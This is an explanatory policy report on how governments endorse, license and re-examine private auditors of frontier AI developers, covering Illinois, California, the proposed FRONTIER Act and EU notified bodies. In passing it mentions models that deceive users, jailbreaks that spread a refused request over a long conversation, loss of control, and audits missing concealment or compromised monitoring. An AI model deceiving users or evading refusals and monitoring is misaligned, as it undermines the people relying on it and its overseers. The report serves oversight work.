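# Government oversight of private AI safety auditors and of the findings they withhold

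## Background: who audits a frontier developer and who checks the auditor

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count, based on computing power, revenue or spending. Several governments want someone outside these companies to check how they handle the dangers of their models, and most of the American schemes written so far give that job to private firms that the developer hires and pays. When a government relies on such a firm's checks instead of its own, or before doing its own, the firm is a *delegated auditor*.

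In rough outline, a developer writes a safety framework that sets out which model abilities would count as dangerous, how the company will test for them, how it guards the model against theft and who decides on a release. It then hires an auditor, who reads internal documents, interviews staff, may run its own tests, and delivers a report. The developer publishes part of that report and sends some version of it to a public body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, recommends much the same arrangement, with summaries or redacted versions for outsiders and the full text for the company's board, its executives and "in some cases, regulatory bodies".

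The auditor sees only what the company shows it, its report leaves out some of what it saw, and the public gets only part of the report. An official may have to decide whether to trust the auditor's conclusion without having seen any test records.

### The basic terms

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon before anyone in the company starts using it. The company trains twelve models in a year. The auditor asks for all twelve test records and gets eleven. They show that staff tested nine of the models before anyone used them, but that engineers had already been working with the other two for a week before the test.

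Each of the two late tests is a *finding*, a specific failure, weakness or deviation that the auditor records. The missing twelfth record is a *scope limitation*, something the auditor could not see or test, which the report should disclose. The auditor then signs an *opinion*, its overall conclusion, which might be that the company kept its promise apart from two minor lapses. The *working papers* behind the opinion are the copied records, the interview notes, and the auditor's reasoning for judging two lapses in eleven to be minor. A different auditor could look at the same eleven records and judge the lapses serious, so a government that receives only the opinion cannot tell how strict its auditor was.

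Audits and evaluations are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and *verification* for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power was used in training. An *audit* can draw on both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure somebody else that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit similarly but puts more weight on independence and pre-existing standards.

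"Evaluation" usually means a test of a model, such as whether it can find flaws in software or will deceive its user. An audit can include such tests, but it also examines the company, including who can copy the model, what happens to models that are never released, and whether the safety team can actually stop a release. Most outside scrutiny so far has covered only the model. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They wrote that frontier auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist.

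They also propose four grades of assurance, because "audited" can mean many different things. At the lowest grade, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, so an audit opinion signed today depends considerably on the company having told the truth. At the highest, the auditor has seen enough to rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two grades not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

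### Following a framework and having a good one

In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether a developer did what its own framework or the law requires. In an *adequacy assessment*, the auditor judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to hold risk to an acceptable level. Suppose a framework promises one afternoon of testing for hacking skills before each release, and the developer holds every session and keeps signed records. The developer would pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy assessment, because one afternoon of testing is plainly not enough.

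The gap matters more here than in accounting because an AI company drafts the safety framework it is audited against, while a listed company cannot draft its own accounting rules. If an AI company expects an audit, it has a reason to promise only what it can easily document. Verma and colleagues quote the scholar Michael Power's remark that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable", which is a fair description of this danger.

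The main federal proposal in the United States, the FRONTIER Act, would require both kinds of check. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes the tiers in the text as introduced. Large developers would undergo an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Only very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would also have to retain an *independent verification organization* (IVO) to judge whether those frameworks are adequate. The bill and California law use the term IVO for a private assessor that government has designated or licensed. According to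 a summary from Trahan's office, an earlier draft already separated the two checks but had IVOs do both, auditing compliance and assessing whether frameworks achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

What counts as "acceptable" is unsettled, and so is test design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that assessors find it notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they want to measure, and that experts agree on little about the key risks or how they might arise. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the field has no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. An adequacy opinion, which is the one worth having, is therefore harder to check than a compliance opinion. A second reader can test a compliance opinion against the framework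 and the records, but an adequacy opinion is largely a matter of judgement, so the second reader may disagree without being able to show that the auditor made a mistake.

### Why governments delegate

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for delegation. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the question, but their reasons are worth considering individually.

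One argument for delegating audits to private firms is that governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand frontier models. That seems right, but delegation mostly moves the shortage to the firms, which may pay better than a ministry but recruit from the same small group of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it has no expert in. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have seen the problem. Amuse on X notes that their bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, report every year on the capacity and independence of the assessor market.

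Another argument for private verifiers is speed. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier model and campaigns for it, argues that the technology moves faster than any law. It wants the government to set one public standard, let competing verifiers improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Competition could well improve the methods, but it could also make them more lenient if the companies under audit choose their own verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

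Businesses already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they pay to break into their systems, so showing it to a private AI auditor would not be unusual. But the same paper found that most private evaluators worked from the outside, while a small number of collaborations with government institutes had tried deeper access, including to models' written-out reasoning and to internal documents. This is evidence against the idea that private auditors see more than officials do. Private evaluators may be starting to get more access. Krywko reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The proposal is voluntary, and no law requires it.

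The last reason not to leave all auditing to governments is that it would concentrate power. Governments will regulate AI, enforce the rules and use the technology for national security in any case. If they also do all the auditing, one institution will have a great deal of control over the industry, and an administration could pressure a company for reasons unrelated to safety. This seems the strongest of the four arguments, since it would hold even if a government had all the experts and access it wanted.

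### The case for government doing it directly

Public agencies already do some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A public auditor does not depend on the developer's fees, and a statute can empower it to demand records that a private firm could only request. The shortage of public experts is partly a result of budget decisions, which legislatures can change.

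Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs House work on AI, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that government has to lead because the companies probably will not take strong enough measures unprompted (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Even Brundage and colleagues say that one lesson from aviation is that delegating audits creates dangerous conflicts of interest. This lesson is in tension with their conclusion, though they would answer that public supervision is meant to manage the conflict.

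Testing a model before release is a much narrower job than auditing a company. No public agency or private firm has shown that it can examine the security, internal use of models and decision-making of half a dozen large developers every year. Nobody has yet tried either public or private auditing at full scale, and the evidence doesn't settle which is better.

### Checking the checker

Brundage and colleagues call a purely private system inadequate and want auditing to be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Under their proposal, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the firms, and punish negligent or misleading audits. The proposal also includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of American listed companies.

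Governments can oversee private auditors through endorsement, re-examination or both. *Endorsement* comes before the audit, when a government approves an auditor or gives the auditor's opinion legal or official weight. *Re-examination* comes afterwards, when a public body checks the opinion itself, which can range from reading the report to repeating the tests.

Officials need some expertise of their own to judge whether an auditor is competent, and they need access to the model to repeat a test. Governments delegated auditing because they lacked both. Delegation still reduces the work, since an agency that reopens two audits out of ten needs far fewer people than one that carries out all ten. But those people must be just as skilled, and they need the auditor's working papers. If the agency has only the auditor's report, it also lacks whatever the developer withheld from the auditor.

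That last possibility is not remote, because the auditor depends on the company it is checking. In the 2025 survey by Brundage and colleagues, evaluators relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Chiodo told Krywko that an embedded auditor gets a badge and a desk, joins staff for Friday drinks, and ends up finding it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Government licensing makes the problem more serious, because readers may take a licensed firm's opinion for the government's own, even if no official has ever looked at the evidence.

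### The rules as of 4 December 2026

| Regime | Status | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Standards and a register of auditors come first |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed; introduced July 2026 | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Target of 31 December 2026 for hiring an outside auditor |
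| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary | August 2025 |

Illinois has enacted a law requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California has enacted two laws on auditors: SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* counts Virginia as the third state, but its law, HB 797, only orders a study of whether and how to license auditors.

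The text of the FRONTIER Act is still changing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral on 23 July to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Democrats then won both chambers. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. The July text would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text of the revision was still unpublished. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,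 2026) summarised the reporting on 1 December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). The provisions of the July text are therefore a guide to what the sponsors wanted, but may not become law.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The hiring date in the table comes from a meeting between officials and the signatories on 3 December, which CNA covered in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

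The European Union divides the work differently. For some high-risk uses of AI, such as biometric identification, the AI Act has member states designate "notified bodies", independent organisations that assess whether a system conforms to the law, as Verma and colleagues explain. These bodies are delegated auditors in the full sense. General-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train, fall under a separate part of the Act, which the European Commission supervises itself. Developers of these models can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice.

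In the United States, the voluntary Accord sets the earliest date for an outside auditor. The first binding duty to undergo an audit comes a year later, in Illinois.

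## How governments endorse auditors and give their opinions legal effect

A government can approve an auditor without giving legal weight to its opinion, and can also do the reverse. Illinois requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, but no official there approves the auditor. California has enacted two laws for approving auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Approval is a judgement about a firm, made before anyone knows what the firm will find, while legal weight applies to a particular opinion. That opinion may satisfy a legal duty, help a developer defend a lawsuit, or lead a regulator to assume that the developer has complied.

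A government that has endorsed a poor auditor can withdraw its approval, but if it has also given the auditor's opinions legal effect, any that a court or regulator has already relied on are much harder to undo.

### Conditions without approval

Illinois SB 315, which has been enacted, lets developers choose their auditors but requires those auditors to be competent and financially independent. Nobody in government decides in advance whether a firm meets these conditions.

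The proposed FRONTIER Act would take the same approach to the annual compliance audit of large developers. Under the July text on Rep. Trahan's website, the auditor would need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the result.

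This is cheap to run, and a new firm can start work at once. But a ban on result-dependent fees doesn't stop the developer from giving next year's contract to another auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they keep getting work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

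Auditors also hold no licence that the government could revoke. If an auditor hired by a large developer proved incompetent, any fine under the federal bill would fall on the developer, and the auditor could keep working for other clients.

### Registration

California enacted AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the bill's official digests, the state's Government Operations Agency must open an online register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes these auditors as those who assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

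To register, an auditor files specified information with the agency and pays an annual fee. The agency publishes information about the auditor and issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in all its advertising. After each audit, the auditor gives the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law in conducting the audit. Anyone can report misconduct through the register. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state attorney general.

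The law bars auditors from taking on a client if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing any company that had employed them in the 12 months before it. Those versions would also have required the agency to keep certain reports for as long as the auditor stayed enrolled, plus ten years. The digest of the enacted text mentions none of these three rules, so on its wording an auditor could start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

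Licensed accountants who meet certain requirements are exempt from some of the filing and independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates when the agency thinks one of them has broken the law. This avoids regulating accountants twice, but it may leave an accountancy board to decide whether somebody tested an AI model properly.

The digest does not describe any check by the agency, before it issues a number, that the applicant can audit a frontier model. The register is useful because it identifies auditors and lets the state remove bad ones, but a customer who sees a state registration number in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a certificate of quality.

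### Designation

SB 813, which California enacted on the same day, does involve a judgement of quality. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs for their demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will select and regulate IVOs, and it must report its working groups' findings to the Legislature. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, the first no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

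One draft of the bill treated IVO status as a higher grade of registration that registered auditors could qualify for. The enacted text makes designation a separate process. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls designation a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Firms can assess AI risks without being designated, and developers are not required to use designated firms.

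Governor Gavin Newsom brought the timetable forward on 18 September with an order that *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) identifies as Executive Order N-9-26. The agency must now publish its application requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months ahead of the statutory date, and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. A governor cannot amend a statute by order, so the ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

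The order also asked for advice on further measures. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, these included placing an IVO inside each frontier company and having IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file under state law. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, in consultation with the state's emergency services office and outside experts.

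The report recommends replacing voluntary designation with a compulsory system. The state would set baseline standards. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into testing procedures, assess the large developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. CalMatters reports that the experts also want California to consider having officials assign auditors to companies. That would most directly address the pressure Saurous described, since an auditor has less reason to please a company that did not choose it. Companies would apparently still pay the auditors, because the report also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing.

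None of this is law. Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days of his 23 November announcement, before he leaves office, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

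### Licensing

The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further than any enacted American law by requiring very large developers to retain an IVO and every IVO to hold a federal licence. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules.

Under the July text, an applicant would submit a plan describing the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The plan would explain how the applicant would keep these tools up to date as models change, and how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it. It would also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. The rules would also require IVOs to disclose their funding sources.

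Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular risks could advise.

That second finding would be very hard to make honestly. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether an IVO's methods were good enough to ensure this before the IVO had assessed anything. If a model speeds up drug research but also slightly raises the chance of a biological attack, no existing test can measure whether the benefits outweigh the risk. The Under Secretary could refuse almost every applicant,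 or could license firms whose plans look thorough.

A very large developer's duty to retain an IVO starts, at the earliest, one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room to take on the work. If the Under Secretary refused every applicant, the duty would never begin, so an official who wanted the law to work would be under pressure to license somebody, even if no applicant was very good.

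Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would write an annual report meant to catch problems of this kind. The office would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, identify barriers to new entrants, assess the firms' independence from the AI industry and recommend changes to protect that independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, only about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so there might be few firms to cover. The office could warn Congress but not revoke a licence.

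### Losing a licence

The July text lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke. These include a materially misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, or a breach of the IVO's duties under the Act.

On the remaining ground, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, even if no accident had happened. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the relevant weakness in a report and recommended corrective action that would have been adequate, that the model fell short because the developer failed to act on the recommendation, and that its own work was not at fault.

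This gives an auditor a strong reason to be candid. Without such a rule, an auditor that notices something awkward can gain by leaving it out, since the client is happier and nobody may ever find out. Under the bill, an auditor that leaves it out risks its whole business. The bill also requires the auditor to recommend an adequate remedy. When nobody knows how to fix a weakness, the only adequate recommendation may be to keep the model off the market, and an IVO that merely advised "further research" would also be at risk.

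But it also gives the auditor a reason to report everything. Say an IVO thinks there is one chance in twenty that users could get past a model's refusal to discuss weapons by spreading the request over a long conversation. Reporting this takes a paragraph, while omitting it leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the weakness is real and the IVO has no defence. An IVO with fifty such suspicions would sensibly list all fifty, so that it could point to the relevant one if the model later proved unsafe, but a reader would struggle to spot the two that matter.

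The bill partly remedies this, though perhaps not deliberately. After the developer responds to a report, the IVO must sign an opinion on whether the response is adequate. An IVO that listed fifty weaknesses and then accepted the repair of ten would have trouble blaming the developer for the other forty. If it insisted on all fifty repairs, it would be in permanent dispute with its own client. IVOs would therefore probably be more candid about serious weaknesses but still list many minor ones to protect themselves. The Under Secretary could reduce the number of minor ones by writing a rule that a weakness counts as reported only if the IVO ranked its severity and said how confident it was.

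Better drafting might close two gaps in the bill. The revocation clause refers to models "verified" by the IVO, but elsewhere the bill has IVOs assess frameworks, governance and safeguards, and it never defines verifying a model. An IVO that had called a developer's safeguards inadequate could argue that it had verified nothing. The bill also requires IVOs to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. Even if an IVO corrects a mistake promptly, the mistake might still count as a fault in its work, which would give it a reason to delay admitting the mistake. It would be useful if a prompt correction protected the licence.

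The larger difficulty is that IVOs may not believe the threat to revoke their licences. If only two or three firms held licences, revoking one could leave a developer without an assessor, and that alone might make the Under Secretary hesitate. The rule also depends on someone in government discovering that a model falls short, and an agency that relies on IVOs for its information may find out after everyone else.

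### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a fuller system of approval, but that system does not cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. Notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. They also assess some biometric systems, mainly where the company has not fully applied the relevant European standards. A public authority does this instead if police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system. Companies check most other high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring and credit scoring.

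The rules on notified bodies are in force. Each member state names a *notifying authority*, which assesses, designates and monitors the notified bodies on its territory. A body that wants to be designated applies to this authority, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation service. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relied on other documents. The notifying authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

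Article 37 of the Act requires the Commission to investigate when it has reason to doubt that a notified body still meets the requirements, and the national authority must give the Commission the relevant information on request. If the Commission concludes that the body does not meet them, it asks the member state to correct the problem, by withdrawing the designation if necessary. If the member state does nothing, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

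A second authority is useful because the first has reasons not to withdraw a designation. Doing so means admitting a mistake and possibly closing a local business. The FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions include no second authority, so an American Under Secretary who had licensed a weak IVO would also decide whether to revoke its licence.

Under the European system, the developer still chooses and pays the assessor. It can pick any notified body with the right designation in any of the 27 member states, so it can look for the most lenient one. A procedure for challenging notified bodies helps only if someone notices that a body is lenient.

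### What an opinion changes in law

The weakest legal effect an audit can have is to satisfy a duty to be audited. In Illinois, a competent report meets that duty even if it contains unwelcome findings.

The verification section of the FRONTIER Act's July text does not itself forbid a developer to release a model after an unfavourable opinion from a licensed IVO. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and attorneys general can seek injunctions to enforce the section. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the Act, suggests a broader power when it describes attorneys general asking a court to block deployment of a product that a verifier finds too dangerous. The opinion's practical force would depend on the Under Secretary's rules, not yet written, which would have to address when corrective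 action becomes mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce has a separate power to issue an emergency order for imminent catastrophic risks.

*Liability protection* gives an opinion much more weight. Early drafts of SB 813 had the California attorney general designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property and the victim sued the developer, the court would have applied a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care.

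A person suing for negligence normally already has to prove carelessness. Under the presumption, the certificate would also have counted as proof of care, which the victim would have had to rebut. That would probably have required the certifier's test records and an expert able to criticise them. The certificate would have been most valuable to a developer when the certifier had missed something, because those are the cases in which a certified model hurts people.

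Legislators dropped the presumption when they rewrote the bill to make a proposed state commission responsible for designation, and the digest of the enacted law contains no liability protection. Supporters of the presumption still want it. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, a summary of a conference session, records Fathom's proposal for a government-authorised market of IVOs whose assessments would carry a rebuttable presumption of a heightened standard of care. Their reasoning is understandable, since a voluntary scheme must give developers a reason to take part. Under the enacted SB 813, a developer's main reason to hire an IVO is that customers or investors might care. The November recommendations would remove the need for an incentive by making verification compulsory.

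The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifier instead. A licensed IVO would be immune from suits over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost a billion dollars in a cyberattack by an assessed model would therefore have no claim against the IVO. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal statute that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. As a matter of law, an IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules could not have committed wilful misconduct.

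The case for immunity is that no small firm could insure itself against a catastrophe, so without immunity there might be no IVOs. That is probably true of unlimited liability, but it is a weaker argument for near-total immunity, because a cap on damages would also make the risk insurable and would leave the IVO with some money at stake. The verification section sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, so an IVO would mainly have to fear losing its licence. This makes the weaknesses of the revocation rule more serious.

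European law gives a company a *presumption of conformity* if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators then presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but they can still show otherwise. Under the AI Act, this applies to high-risk systems and, once suitable standards exist, to general-purpose models. The presumption comes from following the standard, so a private auditor's signature does not create it. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models offers less than this presumption, and only until a standard is available.

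A government can also accept another government's audit rules in place of its own, and the enacted Illinois law provides for this. Recognition spares a developer a second audit of the same framework and spares a state the cost of building its own system. But the state also takes on the other government's standards, including any leniency in them, without having approved the auditor or designed the test. EU countries do this routinely, since a designation by one member state counts in all the others, but unlike American states, they have common requirements and a Commission that can intervene. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose to override state rules in the July version, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois SB 315 among the laws they meant to override.

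### Regulatory markets

Most of these licensing proposals derive from *regulatory markets*, an idea named by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts behind California's November recommendations, and Anthropic would be among the firms audited.

Hadfield and Clark observe that legislators can say what outcomes they want but lack the technical knowledge to write the detailed rules. Industry has that knowledge, but if companies regulate themselves, nobody holds them to what the public wants. Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the outcomes and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Government would monitor the results and withdraw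 licences from regulators that fail.

The scheme works best where results are frequent and easy to count. A government could tell within months if the clients of a self-driving car regulator were crashing too often. Catastrophes are rare, which makes regulators harder to compare by results. If a strict regulator's clients carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year and a lenient regulator's clients carry a 2% risk, the chance of a clean record after five years is about 99% for the strict regulator and about 90% for the lenient one. A government that looked only at results would most likely see no difference between them, while the lenient regulator might have taken most of the customers because it is easier to satisfy.

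Defenders can reply that government would also see smaller incidents, which are more common. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. That would help, although a cautious company that looks hard for incidents may report more than a careless one.

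Critics of licensing also say that the standards are too immature. Krywko's report that the field has no standard for a rigorous audit supports them. The Washington Examiner piece, however, uses the same immaturity to argue for licensing. It argues against simply having the government fund CAISI to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. If nobody knows which tests work, it says, having several teams try is better than letting one agency settle on a method too early.

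This is a good argument for paying several teams to invent tests, but not for giving their opinions legal weight before the tests work. A government could approve assessors now, compare their methods for a few years, and attach liability protection or a presumption later. The enacted SB 813 roughly permits this, since designation brings no liability protection.

Another objection is that the market is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with roughly five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. A verifier loses about a fifth of its possible customers if one company refuses to hire it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators,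 because safety claims now rest on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. Separating auditors' income from their clients' goodwill would remove much of the danger, but also much of the competition for customers that a regulatory market depends on.

A government that licenses auditors still needs experts. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* compares CAISI and IVOs as possible gatekeepers for new models and concludes that both options depend on a properly funded CAISI, which it describes as understaffed.

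A government licence may also attract more trust than it warrants. A licence under the FRONTIER Act would mean only that an official had found a firm's plan adequate on paper, but customers and investors could easily take it for approval of the model itself. Patients made a similar mistake with French breast implants whose maker had passed a notified body's assessment while filling them with industrial silicone. Readers of an unlicensed auditor's opinion at least have reason to ask who the auditor is. The risk seems tolerable if officials regularly re-examine the opinions of the firms they license, but serious otherwise.

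## How a public body re-examines an opinion

An official who doubts an auditor's opinion usually has only the auditor's report to start from. How thoroughly the official can use it to re-examine the opinion depends largely on what the law requires the auditor to write down.

### What the report must contain

Illinois's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties on safety frameworks. These include following the framework, publishing a report on each new model and making no materially false statements about compliance. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge of the framework and have real authority. It must list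 the audit staff and any conflicts of interest, and describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

The words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor wide discretion. The company in the background section trained twelve models, produced eleven test records and tested two of its models a week late. An auditor who thought the late tests immaterial could write that the company had substantially complied and never mention them. The missing twelfth record might not appear either, because the law has no separate heading for scope limitations. The auditor must describe the "nature of the information reviewed", and "test records for the developer's models" would arguably satisfy that requirement.

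The proposed FRONTIER Act asks for more from the IVOs that would assess very large developers. Under the July text, an IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks called for it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer could not sit on a finished report, though it might still argue over drafts. The report would set out:

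- the scope, the period, the materials and the methods
- any limits on what the IVO was able to assess
- the adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards
- any weaknesses, and the corrective action they need

The lead assessor would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the regulations. The Illinois signature, by contrast, certifies only the results. An official could test each of the lead assessor's statements separately.

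The bill's annual compliance audit, which also covers developers below the "very large" threshold, copies the Illinois list almost word for word and has the same gaps.

### How much an opinion can bear

An honest and complete report can still be weak evidence if the auditor had only three weeks and little access. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which an auditor can use to state in the opinion itself how strong the evidence is. The levels depend heavily on access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Gray-box* access adds some internal information, and *white-box* access gives the auditor the whole model, including the numerical weights that determine its behaviour.

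| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that departs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
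| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

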